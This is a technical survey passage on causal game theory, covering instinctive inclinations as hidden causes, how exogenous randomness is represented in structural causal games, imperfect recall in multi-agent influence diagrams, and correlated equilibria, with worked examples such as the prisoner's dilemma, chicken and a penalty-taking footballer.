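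The diagram also makes the difference between good and poor readers look much smaller. In both cases, a prisoner's inclination reveals their circumstances exactly, and the best policy is to stay silent when the circumstances are favourable and betray when they are adverse. The two games differ only in which inclination goes with which circumstances.

Shorter lists of permitted rules are easy to translate. If an agent can only follow its inclination, its decision becomes a chance variable. If it can only fix an action, we remove the arrow from the inclination to the decision. If it can follow or fix but not do the opposite, we can write the permitted rules as the rows of a larger payoff table. Maiti and colleagues do essentially this in their existence proof when they put the restricted game in normal form.

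They nevertheless argue that intuition differs from information because agents do not simply observe their intuitions, an intuition always has the same possible values as the action, and intuitions can coordinate people who have agreed nothing in advance. In their example, advertising inclines both members of a couple towards the same evening out. These differences do not prevent the translation. A chance variable can have actions as its values, and a signal of "ballet" or "football" needs no prior agreement either. How people become aware of an inclination matters in an experiment, but it does not affect which function of the inclination is a best response.

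### Learning from undeliberated behaviour

The natural mechanism is more useful when an analyst has data. The influence diagram above doesn't connect the added signal to what people did before they began to deliberate. In a causal normal form game, the same mechanism produces people's inclination and the action they take without deliberating, so records of people acting on instinct are evidence about their inclinations and about the payoff from following them.

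Such records can mislead about what would happen if a prisoner were told what to do. Suppose all the prisoners on record were poor readers who followed their inclinations. Those who stayed silent got −4.04 on average. If somebody instructs one prisoner to stay silent while the other still follows their inclination, the instructed prisoner has a higher expected payoff, −2.66. The figures differ because circumstances affect both the inclination and the payoff. Every prisoner who stayed silent on instinct had adverse circumstances, while a prisoner who stays silent on instruction may have favourable ones. Statisticians call this unobserved confounding. The university records had the same problem, with temperament as the hidden cause.

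For poor readers, following their inclination yields −2.42 in the records. In an ordinary experiment, which assigns actions at random, mutual betrayal yields −1.92 and betraying is always the better fixed action. Neither the records nor the experiment shows that the prisoners could get 0. To find that out, the experimenter has to record each prisoner's inclination before assigning the action, then compare outcomes separately for each inclination.

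Maiti and colleagues give an algorithm for a harder case, in which player 1 sees the payoffs, both actions and their own inclination, but never player 2's inclination. Both players first act at random for a while. Among poor readers, when player 1 is inclined to stay silent and both players do so, both get −1.4 in about 60% of rounds and −1 in about 40%. These two clusters of payoffs correspond to player 2's two inclinations. The algorithm separates the clusters and matches them across different combinations of actions by their frequency, so it works only if one of player 2's inclinations is more common than the other.

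The algorithm cannot identify which cluster is the inclination to stay silent. This would be a problem if player 2 could only follow the inclination, but not if player 2's equilibrium list contains every rule or only fixed actions, because swapping the labels leaves either of those lists unchanged. Maiti and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds player 1's equilibrium strategy in those two cases. In a test on 100,000 simulated rounds, it recovered every payoff in the poor readers' game to within 0.05.

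The value of instinct also matters when deciding whether to replace people's discretion with a rule. Maiti and colleagues imagine a police officer facing an armed suspect, who is a criminal with probability 0.1. In their calculation, criminals shoot and civilians do not. The officer loses 2 by holding fire against a criminal and 1 by shooting a civilian. Under a law against shooting, the officer gets −0.2 on average. Without the law, officers whose instincts are right 90% of the time would get −0.11, and officers whose instincts are wrong 90% of the time would get −0.99. The law therefore harms officers with good instincts and helps those with bad ones, though both have the same payoff tables. Maiti and colleagues present the law as an equilibrium, but by their payoffs a criminal facing an officer who never shoots would do better not to shoot. A legislature could estimate the value of discretion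 from past records, without knowing which cues the officers pick up.

### Games with several moves

*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2026) extends these models to games in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. Thumm compared total payoffs with those of the classical leader–follower equilibrium in 50 randomly generated games and in 50 runs of five games designed to favour inclinations. The payoffs were identical in all 100 cases. Leaders followed their inclinations in 96% of cases, but took the same actions they would have chosen by deliberating. A simulation of 240 procurement contracts also showed no benefit.

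Thumm then tried to construct a game in which a shared instinct for the best equilibrium would help. The game has three equilibria, worth 15, 10 or 5 to each player. The instinct would help if followers chose among these at random, but a rational leader picks the best one anyway, so the instinct again gave no advantage.

Thumm's explanation is that followers respond to the action they see, not to how the leader arrived at it. This fails when a hidden cause affects both the leader's inclination and the payoffs. Suppose both prisoners are good readers and prisoner 2 sees prisoner 1's choice before choosing. For simplicity, suppose also that prisoner 2 ignores their own inclination. If prisoner 1 would have stayed silent in any circumstances, prisoner 2 expects −0.98 from silence and −0.48 from betrayal, so prisoner 2 betrays. If prisoner 1 stayed silent on instinct, prisoner 1's circumstances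 must be favourable, so prisoner 2 expects −0.6 from silence and −1.2 from betrayal, and stays silent.

If both prisoners can use their inclinations in this sequential version, both can follow them and get 0, the highest payoff in the game. With fixed actions, both would betray and get −1.92. Moving in sequence therefore doesn't always remove the advantage of using inclinations. Thumm's paper contains no payoff equations that include the hidden causes, so it is hard to tell whether inclinations carried any information about payoffs in the tested games. If they didn't, one would expect a difference of zero.

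In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) tested their approach on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. They assumed that body language gives each player an intuition about the opponent's card that is correct 80% of the time. Players who responded to their intuition won steadily against players who used the standard equilibrium strategy. But the winners used information about their opponents' cards that the losers did not, so the result measures the value of that information. Game theorists would predict the same result from an ordinary game with a signal.

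Maiti and Bareinboim also extend the expressiveness theorem to extensive-form games and to Markov games, in which the players' actions change a shared state from one round to the next. They acknowledge in a footnote that the strict version can fail for Markov games. Their proof gives each agent an inclination with the same probabilities as its equilibrium strategy. If that strategy never randomises, the bonus for matching the hidden cause is always zero, so following the inclination yields exactly the equilibrium payoff.

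In their May 2026 report *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim repair this proof by giving one agent an inclination that varies between two actions, whatever the equilibrium strategy is. They also let the hidden causes of an action affect the next state as well as the payoff. Each agent's policy can depend on the state and on its own inclination, and they assume that different agents' inclinations are independent given the state.

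They give two learning algorithms. The first requires every agent's inclination to be revealed after each round, and has a bound on the number of episodes it needs. For two agents with $A$ and $B$ actions, this bound is larger than the usual one for Markov games by a factor of $(AB)^2$, because the algorithm has to learn payoffs separately for every combination of inclinations. At each state it solves a Bayesian game in which each agent's private information is its inclination, the same translation as in the prisoners' influence diagram. The second algorithm does not require the opponent's inclination to be revealed, but it is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only as the data grow without limit, and both players must act at random while they explore.

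In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the total score of an agent trained with the second algorithm stayed near 0 over 10,000 rounds. An opponent who always betrayed lost about 23,000, and one who played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move, lost about 35,000. Tit-for-tat does badly here because the previous move gives no information about the current round's circumstances.

Maiti and Bareinboim also trained simulated robots to reach targets while gusts of wind moved the targets and blocked the robots' sensors. The wind pushed the robots too, and some of them received this push, their natural action, as an extra input. In the cooperative task, these robots scored 7.93 more on average than the others. In a task with an adversary, the gain was 21.01, and it rose from 3.09 in episodes without wind to 29.39 in episodes with at least three gusts. The comparison shows that the extra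 input was valuable when the sensors failed, but not that a standard learning method would do worse with the same input.

### Whether influence diagrams are only associational

Multi-agent influence diagrams can be used to predict what happens when an agent changes its decision rule, so Maiti and Bareinboim's description of them as "fundamentally associational", in their paper on sequential games, is too strong. They mean that the arrows represent probabilistic or informational dependence, not causal mechanisms. They are right that Koller and Milch did not require causal arrows, and the medical diagram with its arrow reversed shows what can go wrong as a result.

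The claim is also out of date for the family of models as a whole. The causal games that Hammond and colleagues introduced in 2023 have causal arrows by definition, and their structural causal games also handle counterfactuals. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) adds a sound and complete set of basic interventions, which an analyst can combine to study any more complicated one. Maiti and Bareinboim mention the 2023 work only in a footnote, which refers readers to the earlier paper for its limitations. They also list influence diagrams among the models they strictly generalise, but their theorems cover only extensive-form and Markov games.

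In that earlier paper, Maiti and colleagues object that structural causal games are Markovian, which means that each variable has its own independent source of randomness. An action and its payoff therefore cannot share an exogenous cause. They add that an agent in a Markovian model knows its reasons for acting, which would rule out the instinctive behaviour they want to study.

The exogenous variables in a model can all be independent even if the agent doesn't know where its inclination comes from. A modeller can draw the hidden cause as a chance variable, with arrows to the inclination and the payoff but none to the decision. In Koller and Milch's example, the health of the neighbour's tree is hidden from Alice in this way.

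The drawback is that the modeller has to give the hidden cause a set of possible values and a probability distribution. In causal diagrams like those Maiti and colleagues use, a two-headed arrow between an action and its payoff means that they share a common cause, which the modeller doesn't have to specify. This helps an analyst who has plenty of data on how people behave but no theory of why.

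## Placing the randomness in one agent's choice

In one equilibrium of the job-market game, a hard worker goes to university with probability 1/2. A structural causal game needs deterministic functions, so the modeller has to move the worker's randomness into an exogenous variable.

One way to represent a random choice is to give the worker a random number $E$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A hard worker goes to university if $E$ is below 1/2, and a lazy one never goes. The same method works for any rule that assigns probabilities to two actions. The agent takes the first action if $E$ is below that action's probability, and otherwise takes the second.

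But a hard worker could just as well go when $E$ is above 1/2, or when its third decimal digit is even. Infinitely many functions produce the same decision rule. Many of their differences are harmless, but some change the answers to counterfactual questions.

### One decision rule, many functions

Suppose a footballer takes a penalty on a pitch that is dry or wet. He can see which it is, and in either case he shoots left or right with probability 1/2 each. He might toss one coin and shoot left on heads, whatever the pitch. He might toss one coin and shoot left on heads if the pitch is dry, but right on heads if it is wet. Or he might have two independent coins, one for dry pitches and one for wet.

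Nobody could tell these methods apart by watching him, whether or not they watered the pitch first, because he shoots left half the time on both surfaces. But suppose he shot left on a dry pitch. If the pitch had been wet, he would certainly have shot left with one coin used the same way, and certainly not with the reversed coin. With two coins, the probability that he would have shot left is 1/2.

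There are only four functions from the state of the pitch to a shot, and the three methods give them different probabilities.

| Function | Same coin | Reversed coin | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left on both | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Left if dry, right if wet | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Right if dry, left if wet | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Right on both | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Other columns are possible. If $r$ is the probability of "left on both", the footballer's decision rule requires the remaining probabilities to be $\frac12-r$, $\frac12-r$ and $r$, where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If he shoots left on a dry pitch, the probability that he would have shot left on a wet one is $r/\frac12=2r$, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

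Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, call a variable that selects one of these functions a response-function variable. With two actions and two contexts it has four values, and with three actions and five contexts it has $3^5=243$. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) shows that the exogenous variable behind a choice, however complicated, only switches between such functions. So it makes no difference whether a hard worker looks at the size of $E$ or at its third digit, because either way half the values of $E$ select "go if hard-working" and half select "never go".

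Even when a decision rule does not determine the answer to a counterfactual question, it can limit the possible answers. In Balke and Pearl's example, Bob comes to a party with probability 0.9 if Ann comes, and stays away with probability 0.9 if she stays away. One evening, neither comes. If Bob's exceptions are due to anger, which makes him do the opposite of whatever Ann does, the probability that he would have come if Ann had is 100%, because his absence shows that he is not angry. If he sometimes misses parties because he is ill or busy, Balke and Pearl put the probability at 90%.

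Answering 90% means treating Bob's absence as no evidence about his health. If an illness would have kept him at home with or without Ann, his absence raises the probability that he is ill from 1/10 to 1/9, and the answer is 8/9. More generally, let $x$ be the probability that Bob would come whatever Ann did, which is at most 0.1. The probability that he would come if and only if Ann did is then $0.9-x$, so the answer is $(0.9-x)/0.9$, which lies between 8/9 and 1. Balke and Pearl find such intervals by searching over all the response-function probabilities that fit the data. An analyst can narrow the intervals with further beliefs, such as ruling out spite, which makes $x$ equal to 0.1 and the answer exactly 8/9.

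The ambiguity disappears if the agent randomises in only one of the two contexts, as is the case for every decision rule in the Nash equilibria of the job-market game. When half the hard workers study, the firm hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates. If it hired a particular graduate, the probability that it would have hired them without a degree is 4/5 under every representation, because hiring a graduate reveals nothing about the firm's draw.

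### A separate draw for every rule and context

A modeller might let the agent choose both a function and the distribution of its own noise, as someone might choose how to weight a coin. Using response-function variables for decisions has the same result. When the footballer changes his probability of shooting left, the probabilities of the four functions change, so he has in effect chosen the distribution of an exogenous variable.

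Hammond and colleagues reject this for two reasons. First, a decision rule would no longer be simply a set of probabilities for actions, as it is in an ordinary causal game. Second, a change announced before agents choose their policies could alter the distribution of the noise, whereas nothing inside a structural causal model is supposed to influence an exogenous variable. Counterfactuals would also be difficult to calculate in practice. The calculation carries the exogenous variables over from the actual case to the imagined one, and it is unclear what to carry over if the agent would have chosen different probabilities.

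In this construction, the agent controls only the decision. Each pair of a decision rule the agent could adopt and a context it could face has its own action, drawn in advance and independently of the others, with the probabilities that the rule gives in that context. When the agent adopts a rule and meets a context, it takes the action already drawn for that pair.

Formally, the exogenous variable $E_D$ of a decision $D$ is the whole cabinet. It contains a variable $E_D^{\pi_D,pa}$ for each rule $\pi_D$ and each set of values $pa$ that the agent might observe, and

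$$\Pr\left(E_D^{\pi_D,pa}=d\right)=\pi_D(d\mid pa).$$

The deterministic version of the rule, written with a dot, gives probability 1 to the action in the right envelope:

$$\dot\pi_D(d\mid pa,e_D)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } e_D^{\pi_D,pa}=d,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The footballer's current rule uses two envelopes, one for dry pitches and one for wet, and each is equally likely to contain "left" or "right". If he switched to shooting left with probability 0.7 on dry pitches and 0.2 on wet ones, he would use two other envelopes. There is a continuum of possible rules, so there is a continuum of envelopes.

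Hammond and colleagues then state, as their Proposition 4, that random decision rules and deterministic ones of this form correspond one to one. Averaging over the contents of the cabinet recovers the original rule:

$$\int \dot\pi_D(d\mid pa,e_D)\,\Pr(e_D)\,de_D=\pi_D(d\mid pa).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the relevant envelope contains $d$. Two different random rules have different averages, so they cannot share a deterministic version. The correspondence depends on restricting the agent to functions of this form. For example, a footballer on a dry pitch who looked in the envelope for wet pitches would be using a function outside the permitted set.

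As a result, agents have the same choices as in a causal game without exogenous variables, and the expected utilities, best responses and equilibria are unchanged. Hammond and colleagues say in a footnote that many other constructions would also have these properties. They prefer independent draws because these are in the spirit of behavioural policies, in which an agent randomises separately at each decision.

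### What separate draws assume

Suppose the footballer's probability of shooting left on a dry pitch had been 0.51 instead of 0.50. That is a different rule with a different envelope, so his shot would have been different with probability

$$0.50\times0.49+0.50\times0.51=0.5.$$

With a threshold draw, his shot changes only if $E$ falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which has probability 0.01. If the change in the rule is only one part in a million, this probability shrinks in proportion, but under independent draws the shot still changes about half the time.

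Small changes like this arise whenever a policy shifts an equilibrium slightly. If the government had announced a subsidy of 0.05 for every student, then in the equilibrium where half the hard workers study, the firm would have hired non-graduates with probability 0.81 instead of 0.80, and the workers' rule would not have changed. With independent draws, a non-graduate whom the firm rejected would have had a job under the subsidy with probability 0.81. With a threshold draw, that probability is $0.01/0.20=0.05$, since only the applicants nearest the cutoff would have benefited. Both models give the same net number of people helped by the subsidy, but they disagree almost completely about which people those are.

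Independence between contexts also gives odd answers about fairness. Suppose the firm sees each applicant's sex but ignores it, hiring four in five non-graduates of either sex. The envelopes for men and women are separate, so a non-graduate woman whom the firm rejected would have been hired with probability 4/5 had she been a man. Hammond and colleagues hope that people will use causal games to study fairness, and they describe a decision as counterfactually unfair if changing a protected attribute would change it. By that description, a firm that ignores sex would look discriminatory in this case. With a threshold draw, the firm would have rejected her even if she had been a man, as expected.

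### Coins, seeds and moods

The right representation depends on how the agent actually randomises.

A program that draws its random numbers from a fixed seed is deterministic once we know the seed. If it draws one number before reading the state of the pitch and compares it with the probability of shooting left, it is using a threshold draw. The number is then the same for dry and wet pitches, and stays the same if the rule changes slightly. If the program instead combines the seed with the state of the pitch, the numbers for dry and wet pitches are practically unrelated. Independent draws then describe the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know the seed, but someone who knows it can rerun the program to find out what it would have done.

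Independent draws fit a fresh coin best when the agent tosses it after seeing the context. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) cites an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which someone must spin and fire one of two guns, one with six chambers and one with seven, each holding a single bullet. They treat the outcomes for the two guns as independent, so knowing that someone survived a shot from one doesn't help predict what would have happened with the other. They do this whether the spin is unpredictable in principle or we just don't know what determines it.

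The timing of the coin toss matters, though. If the footballer tosses his coin in the dressing room, the state of the pitch cannot affect how it lands, so it is more natural to hold the result fixed. (If he uses the toss to choose a complete plan for both pitches, he is following a mixed policy.) It is also more natural to hold the result fixed when the rule changes, because moving the line between "left" and "right" on a spinner by 1% does not change where the spinner landed.

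A private mood such as Bob's anger lasts across contexts, so independent draws misrepresent it. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) make the same independence assumption about ordinary variables, and warn that it can fail when a hidden variable affects the outcome under several settings of the parents. They think the assumption is appropriate when all of a variable's parents, including the exogenous ones, are observable and screen the variable off from everything else. A modeller who suspects a mood can represent it as a chance variable, like the prisoners' inclinations, and keep independent draws for the remaining randomness.

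### Whether data could decide between representations

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects that nobody can observe such quantities or test the assumptions about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. The footballer, for example, takes each penalty on only one pitch. A million penalties on each surface would establish that he shoots left half the time on both, but $r$ could still be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. Testing him on both surfaces in one afternoon would not help much, because he might toss a new coin or be in a different mood for the second penalty.

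In a published comment on that paper, Pearl (2000) replied that counterfactuals have as clear an empirical content as scientific laws. He starts from real background factors, whose probabilities determine how likely each pair of responses is, such as "left if dry, right if wet". This works for the program with a seed, because the seed is a real background factor that someone can look up. Dawid and Didelez (2012) argued that in other cases, treating a response variable as a real attribute is a strong assumption of determinism, because anyone who measured the attribute could predict every response without error.

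Beckers agrees with Dawid and shows that such an attribute may not exist even in a deterministic world. To simplify his example, suppose a ball lands in one of three slots, lighting a red, green or blue lamp respectively, and nothing else about the ball makes any difference. If a model records only whether the ball landed in the first slot, then when the ball lands elsewhere, the model leaves it to chance whether the lamp is green or blue. Making the model deterministic would require another variable that could vary independently of the existing one. That variable would have to take different values even when the ball is in the first slot, where there is no further fact about the ball for those values to describe.

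Beckers nevertheless thinks that counterfactuals have definite probabilities in such models. If a model includes every real cause, nothing connects the remaining randomness in one context with the randomness in another, so the draws should be independent. Under that assumption, each counterfactual has a single probability, which is 1/2 for the footballer. Dawid had suggested treating outcomes as independent "across complementary universes" once all relevant background factors are known. Beckers proves that his proposal is equivalent to Galhotra and Halpern's.

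This gives independent draws a better justification than simplicity, but only for contexts. The justification doesn't cover what an agent would have done under a slightly different decision rule, where Hammond and colleagues' construction gives its strangest results. It also requires the model to be complete. In a multi-agent influence diagram, the parents of a decision are only what the agent observes, so completeness would mean that nothing else, such as a mood, a habit or a half-remembered coin toss, affects the choice. Beckers expects completeness to be easiest to establish for systems built by people, such as computer programs. It is hard to believe for a human footballer, and an analyst who knows only the footballer's decision rule can conclude only that the answer lies between 0 and 1.

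## Representing randomness shared between decisions or agents

When an agent makes several choices, or several agents choose at once, their random draws may be related. In Hammond and colleagues' structural causal games, all exogenous variables are independent, so two decisions can be related only through other variables in the diagram. If two decisions depend on the same coin toss, for example, the modeller has to include the toss as a variable.

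### One coin for two decisions

Suppose Bob writes "heads" or "tails" on a form today, and again tomorrow, when he will have forgotten today's entry. Alice guesses "heads" or "tails" without seeing the form. She pays Bob 1 if his two entries match each other and differ from her guess, and nothing otherwise. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) studies the same game with payoffs of 1 and −1.

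Bob wants matching entries that Alice can't predict. With a mixed policy, he tosses a coin before play and writes heads both times or tails both times. He wins half the time whatever Alice guesses. He can't guarantee more than that, because if Alice also tosses a coin, matching entries win half the time and mismatched entries never win.

With a behavioural policy, Bob randomises separately each day. Let $p$ be the probability that he writes heads today and $q$ the probability that he writes heads tomorrow. The entries are independent, so he wins with probability $pq$ if Alice guesses tails and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if she guesses heads. The product of these two probabilities is

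$$p(1-p)\cdot q(1-q)\le\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16},$$

so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Bob can secure exactly 1/4 by tossing a fair coin each day.

The game has no equilibrium in behavioural policies. Suppose it had one, in which Alice guessed heads with probability $x$. Bob could win with probability $x$ by writing tails twice, or $1-x$ by writing heads twice. One of these is at least 1/2, so his equilibrium payoff would be at least 1/2. But Alice's best response would limit Bob's payoff to the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$, which is at most 1/4, a contradiction.

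Nash's existence proof fails here because it requires the average of two best responses to be a best response. If Alice tosses a fair coin, "heads twice" and "tails twice" are both best responses for Bob. Averaging the two plans' probabilities separately for each day gives $p=q=1/2$, so his entries disagree half the time. A mixed policy avoids this because Bob always carries out one plan or the other. Wichardt (2008) had already found a counterexample of this kind for game trees, in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*.

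Fox and colleagues represent the coin in the diagram as a correlation variable, which has no parents and has an arrow to each of Bob's decisions. It is a decision variable, because Bob chooses its probabilities. Each of its values selects a behavioural policy. If it has only one possible value, Bob has an ordinary behavioural policy, and if every policy it selects is deterministic, he has a mixed policy. He can also randomise both the correlation variable and his individual decisions, which Fox and colleagues call a behavioural mixture.

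### Perfect and sufficient recall

Bob would not need the coin if he could remember today's entry. If the graph had an arrow from today's decision to tomorrow's, he could write heads today with probability 1/2 and copy today's entry tomorrow.

An agent has perfect recall if its decisions have an order $D_1,\dots,D_m$ in which each later decision has among its parents every earlier decision and everything the agent observed there:

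$$Pa_{D_j}\cup\{D_j\}\subseteq Pa_{D_k}\quad\text{whenever } j<k.$$

Hammond and colleagues prove that, for every mixed policy of such an agent, there is a behavioural policy that gives each outcome the same probability as the mixed policy does, whatever the other agents do. This is a version of a theorem Harold Kuhn proved for game trees in 1953.

Sufficient recall is a weaker condition than perfect recall. One decision rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can change which choice of the second is best. These relations can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each rule to every rule it is relevant to. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own rules contain no cycle. Bob's rules form a cycle, because the best entry for each day depends on the other day's entry. If he were instead playing two unrelated games against different opponents, and forgot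 the first before the second, he would have sufficient recall without perfect recall. He could still use one coin for both games, and no behavioural policy would reproduce the correlation between his choices, but that correlation would not change his expected payoff.

A similar condition for the whole game, called sufficient information, requires the arrows among all the agents' rules to contain no cycle.

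| Condition | Nash equilibrium that must exist |
|---|---|
| None | In mixed policies |
| Every agent has perfect recall | In behavioural policies |
| Every agent has sufficient recall | In behavioural policies |
| The game has sufficient information | In deterministic policies |

In the job-market game, the worker and the firm each make one decision, so both have perfect recall. Each agent's best decision rule depends on the other's, so the game lacks sufficient information. The game still has deterministic equilibria, although the table does not guarantee them.

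Sufficient recall also guarantees a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which agents play best responses in every part of the game that can be solved separately. Hammond and colleagues note that without sufficient recall, a game may have no such equilibrium, even in mixed policies.

Another repair is to weaken the definition of equilibrium. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) develops "multiselves" equilibria, which treat an agent at different decision points as different selves, and proves that one always exists. In Bob's game, tossing a fair coin each day is stable in this sense if Alice also tosses one, because Bob gains nothing by changing only one day's entry. However, he gets only 1/4, and could get 1/2 by changing both days' entries.

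### When separate draws are better

Bob forgets what he did, whereas an absent-minded agent does not know whether it has already acted. Fox and colleagues take their example of absent-mindedness from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver on a road with two identical-looking exits cannot remember, on reaching the second, whether he has already passed the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

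The driver has a single decision rule, which governs both junctions. With a deterministic rule he either leaves at the first exit or never leaves, so no mixed policy is worth more than 1. If he exits with probability $x$ at each junction, using a new draw each time, his expected payoff is

$$4x(1-x)+(1-x)^2.$$

The expected payoff is largest at $x=1/3$, where it equals 4/3. If a modeller instead uses one random number for the whole trip, the driver leaves at the first exit when the number is below 1/3 and otherwise passes both exits, so his expected payoff is only 2/3.

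Bob's guaranteed payoff halves if he randomises independently at each decision, but the driver needs that independence. Fox and colleagues prove that an agent who is not absent-minded always has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any behavioural one, as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed. Bob's only reason to randomise is to stop Alice from predicting his choices, whereas the driver does better by randomising even without an opponent.

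### The cost of computing an equilibrium

A mixed policy can need many more parameters than a behavioural policy. A decision between two actions with three binary parents has 8 possible contexts, so a behavioural rule needs 8 probabilities. The same decision has $2^8=256$ deterministic rules, so a mixed policy, which is a distribution over them, needs 255 probabilities.

Fox and colleagues also classify how hard these games are to solve in the worst case. Deciding whether an agent has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold is NP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete. Roughly, there are too many policies to search, and computing the value of even one can be hard. If the graph is close enough to a tree (has bounded treewidth), the value of a policy is easy to compute, but there are still too many policies to search, and the problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a given profile is a Nash equilibrium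 is coNP$^{\text{PP}}$-complete in general and coNP-complete when treewidth is bounded.

Finding an equilibrium in mixed policies is PPAD-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method, even though an equilibrium always exists. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists in behavioural policies is even harder. This problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time. Checking for sufficient recall is quick, though, and an analyst who finds it doesn't need to decide whether a behavioural equilibrium exists. Fox and colleagues recommend keeping to models with few decisions and tree-like graphs.

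### Correlated equilibrium

Mixed policies let one agent coordinate its own decisions, but different agents still randomise independently. *Quantum Game Theory* (2011) points out that the usual account of mixed strategies assumes this independence, which can fail in the real world.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Each cell gives driver 1's payoff, then driver 2's.

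| | Driver 2 yields | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other yields, and a symmetric one in which both randomise. If the other driver yields with probability $y$, a driver's expected payoff is $6y+2(1-y)=4y+2$ from yielding and $7y$ from daring. These are equal at $y=2/3$, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3.

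*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes a mediator who can raise both drivers' expected payoffs. The mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", and gets 7 by daring but would get 6 by yielding. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either message, so yielding has an expected payoff of $(6+2)/2=4$ and daring $(7+0)/2=3.5$. Both drivers therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of $(6+2+7)/3=5$.

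In general, a probability distribution $p$ over pairs of actions is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by replacing a recommended action $a$ with another action $a'$. For agent 1, with payoff $u_1$, the condition is

$$\sum_b p(a,b)\,[u_1(a,b)-u_1(a',b)]\ge0\quad\text{for all } a,a',$$

and agent 2 has a matching one. For a mediator who never causes a crash and treats the drivers alike, this means that both may yield at most twice as often as driver 1 alone does. The best such scheme has both yield half the time and gives each driver 5.25.

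The messages have to be private. If both drivers knew that the mediator had chosen "both yield", each would dare.

The timing of the mediator's advice also matters when agents observe something before they act. In a version of the job-market game from Fox and colleagues, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy sends the firm one of two free signals, a red or a blue letter. A job is worth 4 to a hard worker and 6 to a lazy one. The firm gets 10 by hiring a hard worker, 0 by hiring a lazy one and 6 by hiring nobody. If the mediator gives the worker a complete plan at the start, the firm never hires in any correlated equilibrium. If the mediator instead picks a colour at random and reveals it to a hard worker but not to a lazy one, a lazy worker guesses right half the time. A letter of the right colour then comes from a hard worker with probability 2/3, so hiring on that colour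 gives the firm an expected 20/3, more than the 6 from hiring nobody. The worker's expected payoff rises from 0 to 3.5, and the firm's from 6 to 6.5.

Fox and colleagues call this a MAID correlated equilibrium, and prove that a computer can find one in polynomial time if the graph has bounded treewidth and the agents have sufficient recall. The scheme requires that a lazy worker cannot see the message meant for a hard-working one. This is a substantial assumption, since the mediator must know the worker's temperament. *Folk Theorems for Social Learning* (2026) uses a weaker device, which receives no reports from the players and so lets them correlate their actions but not communicate.

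### Choosing how to draw the shared randomness

The simplest option is to add a chance variable that both agents observe, such as a traffic light, with arrows to both decisions. This assumes that both drivers see the light and that each knows the other does. Whatever the colour, they face an ordinary game of chicken, so in equilibrium they play one of its Nash equilibria. A light that gives each driver priority half the time gives each an expected payoff of 4.5. No public signal can give both drivers more than 14/3, because their expected payoffs in any Nash equilibrium of this game add up to at most 28/3.

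Representing Aumann's mediator requires two signals with a common cause. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) describe a version in which chance picks X, Y or Z with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it was X and dares if it was, while player 2 learns only whether it was Z and dares if it was. The common cause has an arrow to each signal, and each signal has an arrow to the decision of the player who receives it. This structure represents agents who receive different information and know how it is related. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) defines a correlated equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game with this kind of signalling device added.

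Nobody has to send the signals deliberately. Aumann imagines two people who went to the same business school and a third who doesn't know what the school teaches. The third expects the other two to act alike but can't guess what they will do. In Aumann's view, the probabilities describe what the other players don't know, so nobody needs to toss a coin.

The remaining option is to let the exogenous variables of two decisions depend on each other, much as Maiti and colleagues let an action and its payoff share a hidden cause. This assumes that something the agents neither observe nor control relates their choices. For example, two programs may take their random numbers from the same clock without their programmers knowing. If each program yields in chicken when its number is below 2/3, both yield two thirds of the time and they crash the other third. Each program then averages 4, although the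 programmers expected 14/3.

When noise can be dependent, the agents' decision rules also no longer determine their payoffs. Suppose Bob writes heads with probability 1/2 each day and Alice guesses at random. On average, Bob gets 1/4 if his draws are independent, 1/2 if the same number decides both entries in the same way, and 0 if it decides them in opposite ways, although his decision rules are identical in all three cases. To make it possible to compute a best response, a modeller who allows dependent noise must therefore specify how the draws are related under every combination of rules the agents might adopt.

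If an agent can notice an influence before acting, the agent can respond to it, so it should be modelled as a private signal, with an arrow to the decision, rather than as dependent noise. If the agent also chooses the probabilities, as Bob does with his coin, the influence is a correlation variable.

### How a wrong choice shows in the records

Suppose an analyst has records of 900 rounds of chicken. The table gives the expected counts if the drivers play the symmetric equilibrium independently, follow a traffic light, obey Aumann's mediator, or use programs that share a random number.

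| Outcome | Independent | Traffic light | Private signals | Shared number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 400 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| Only driver 1 dares | 200 | 450 | 300 | 0 |
| Only driver 2 dares | 200 | 450 | 300 | 0 |
| Both dare | 100 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

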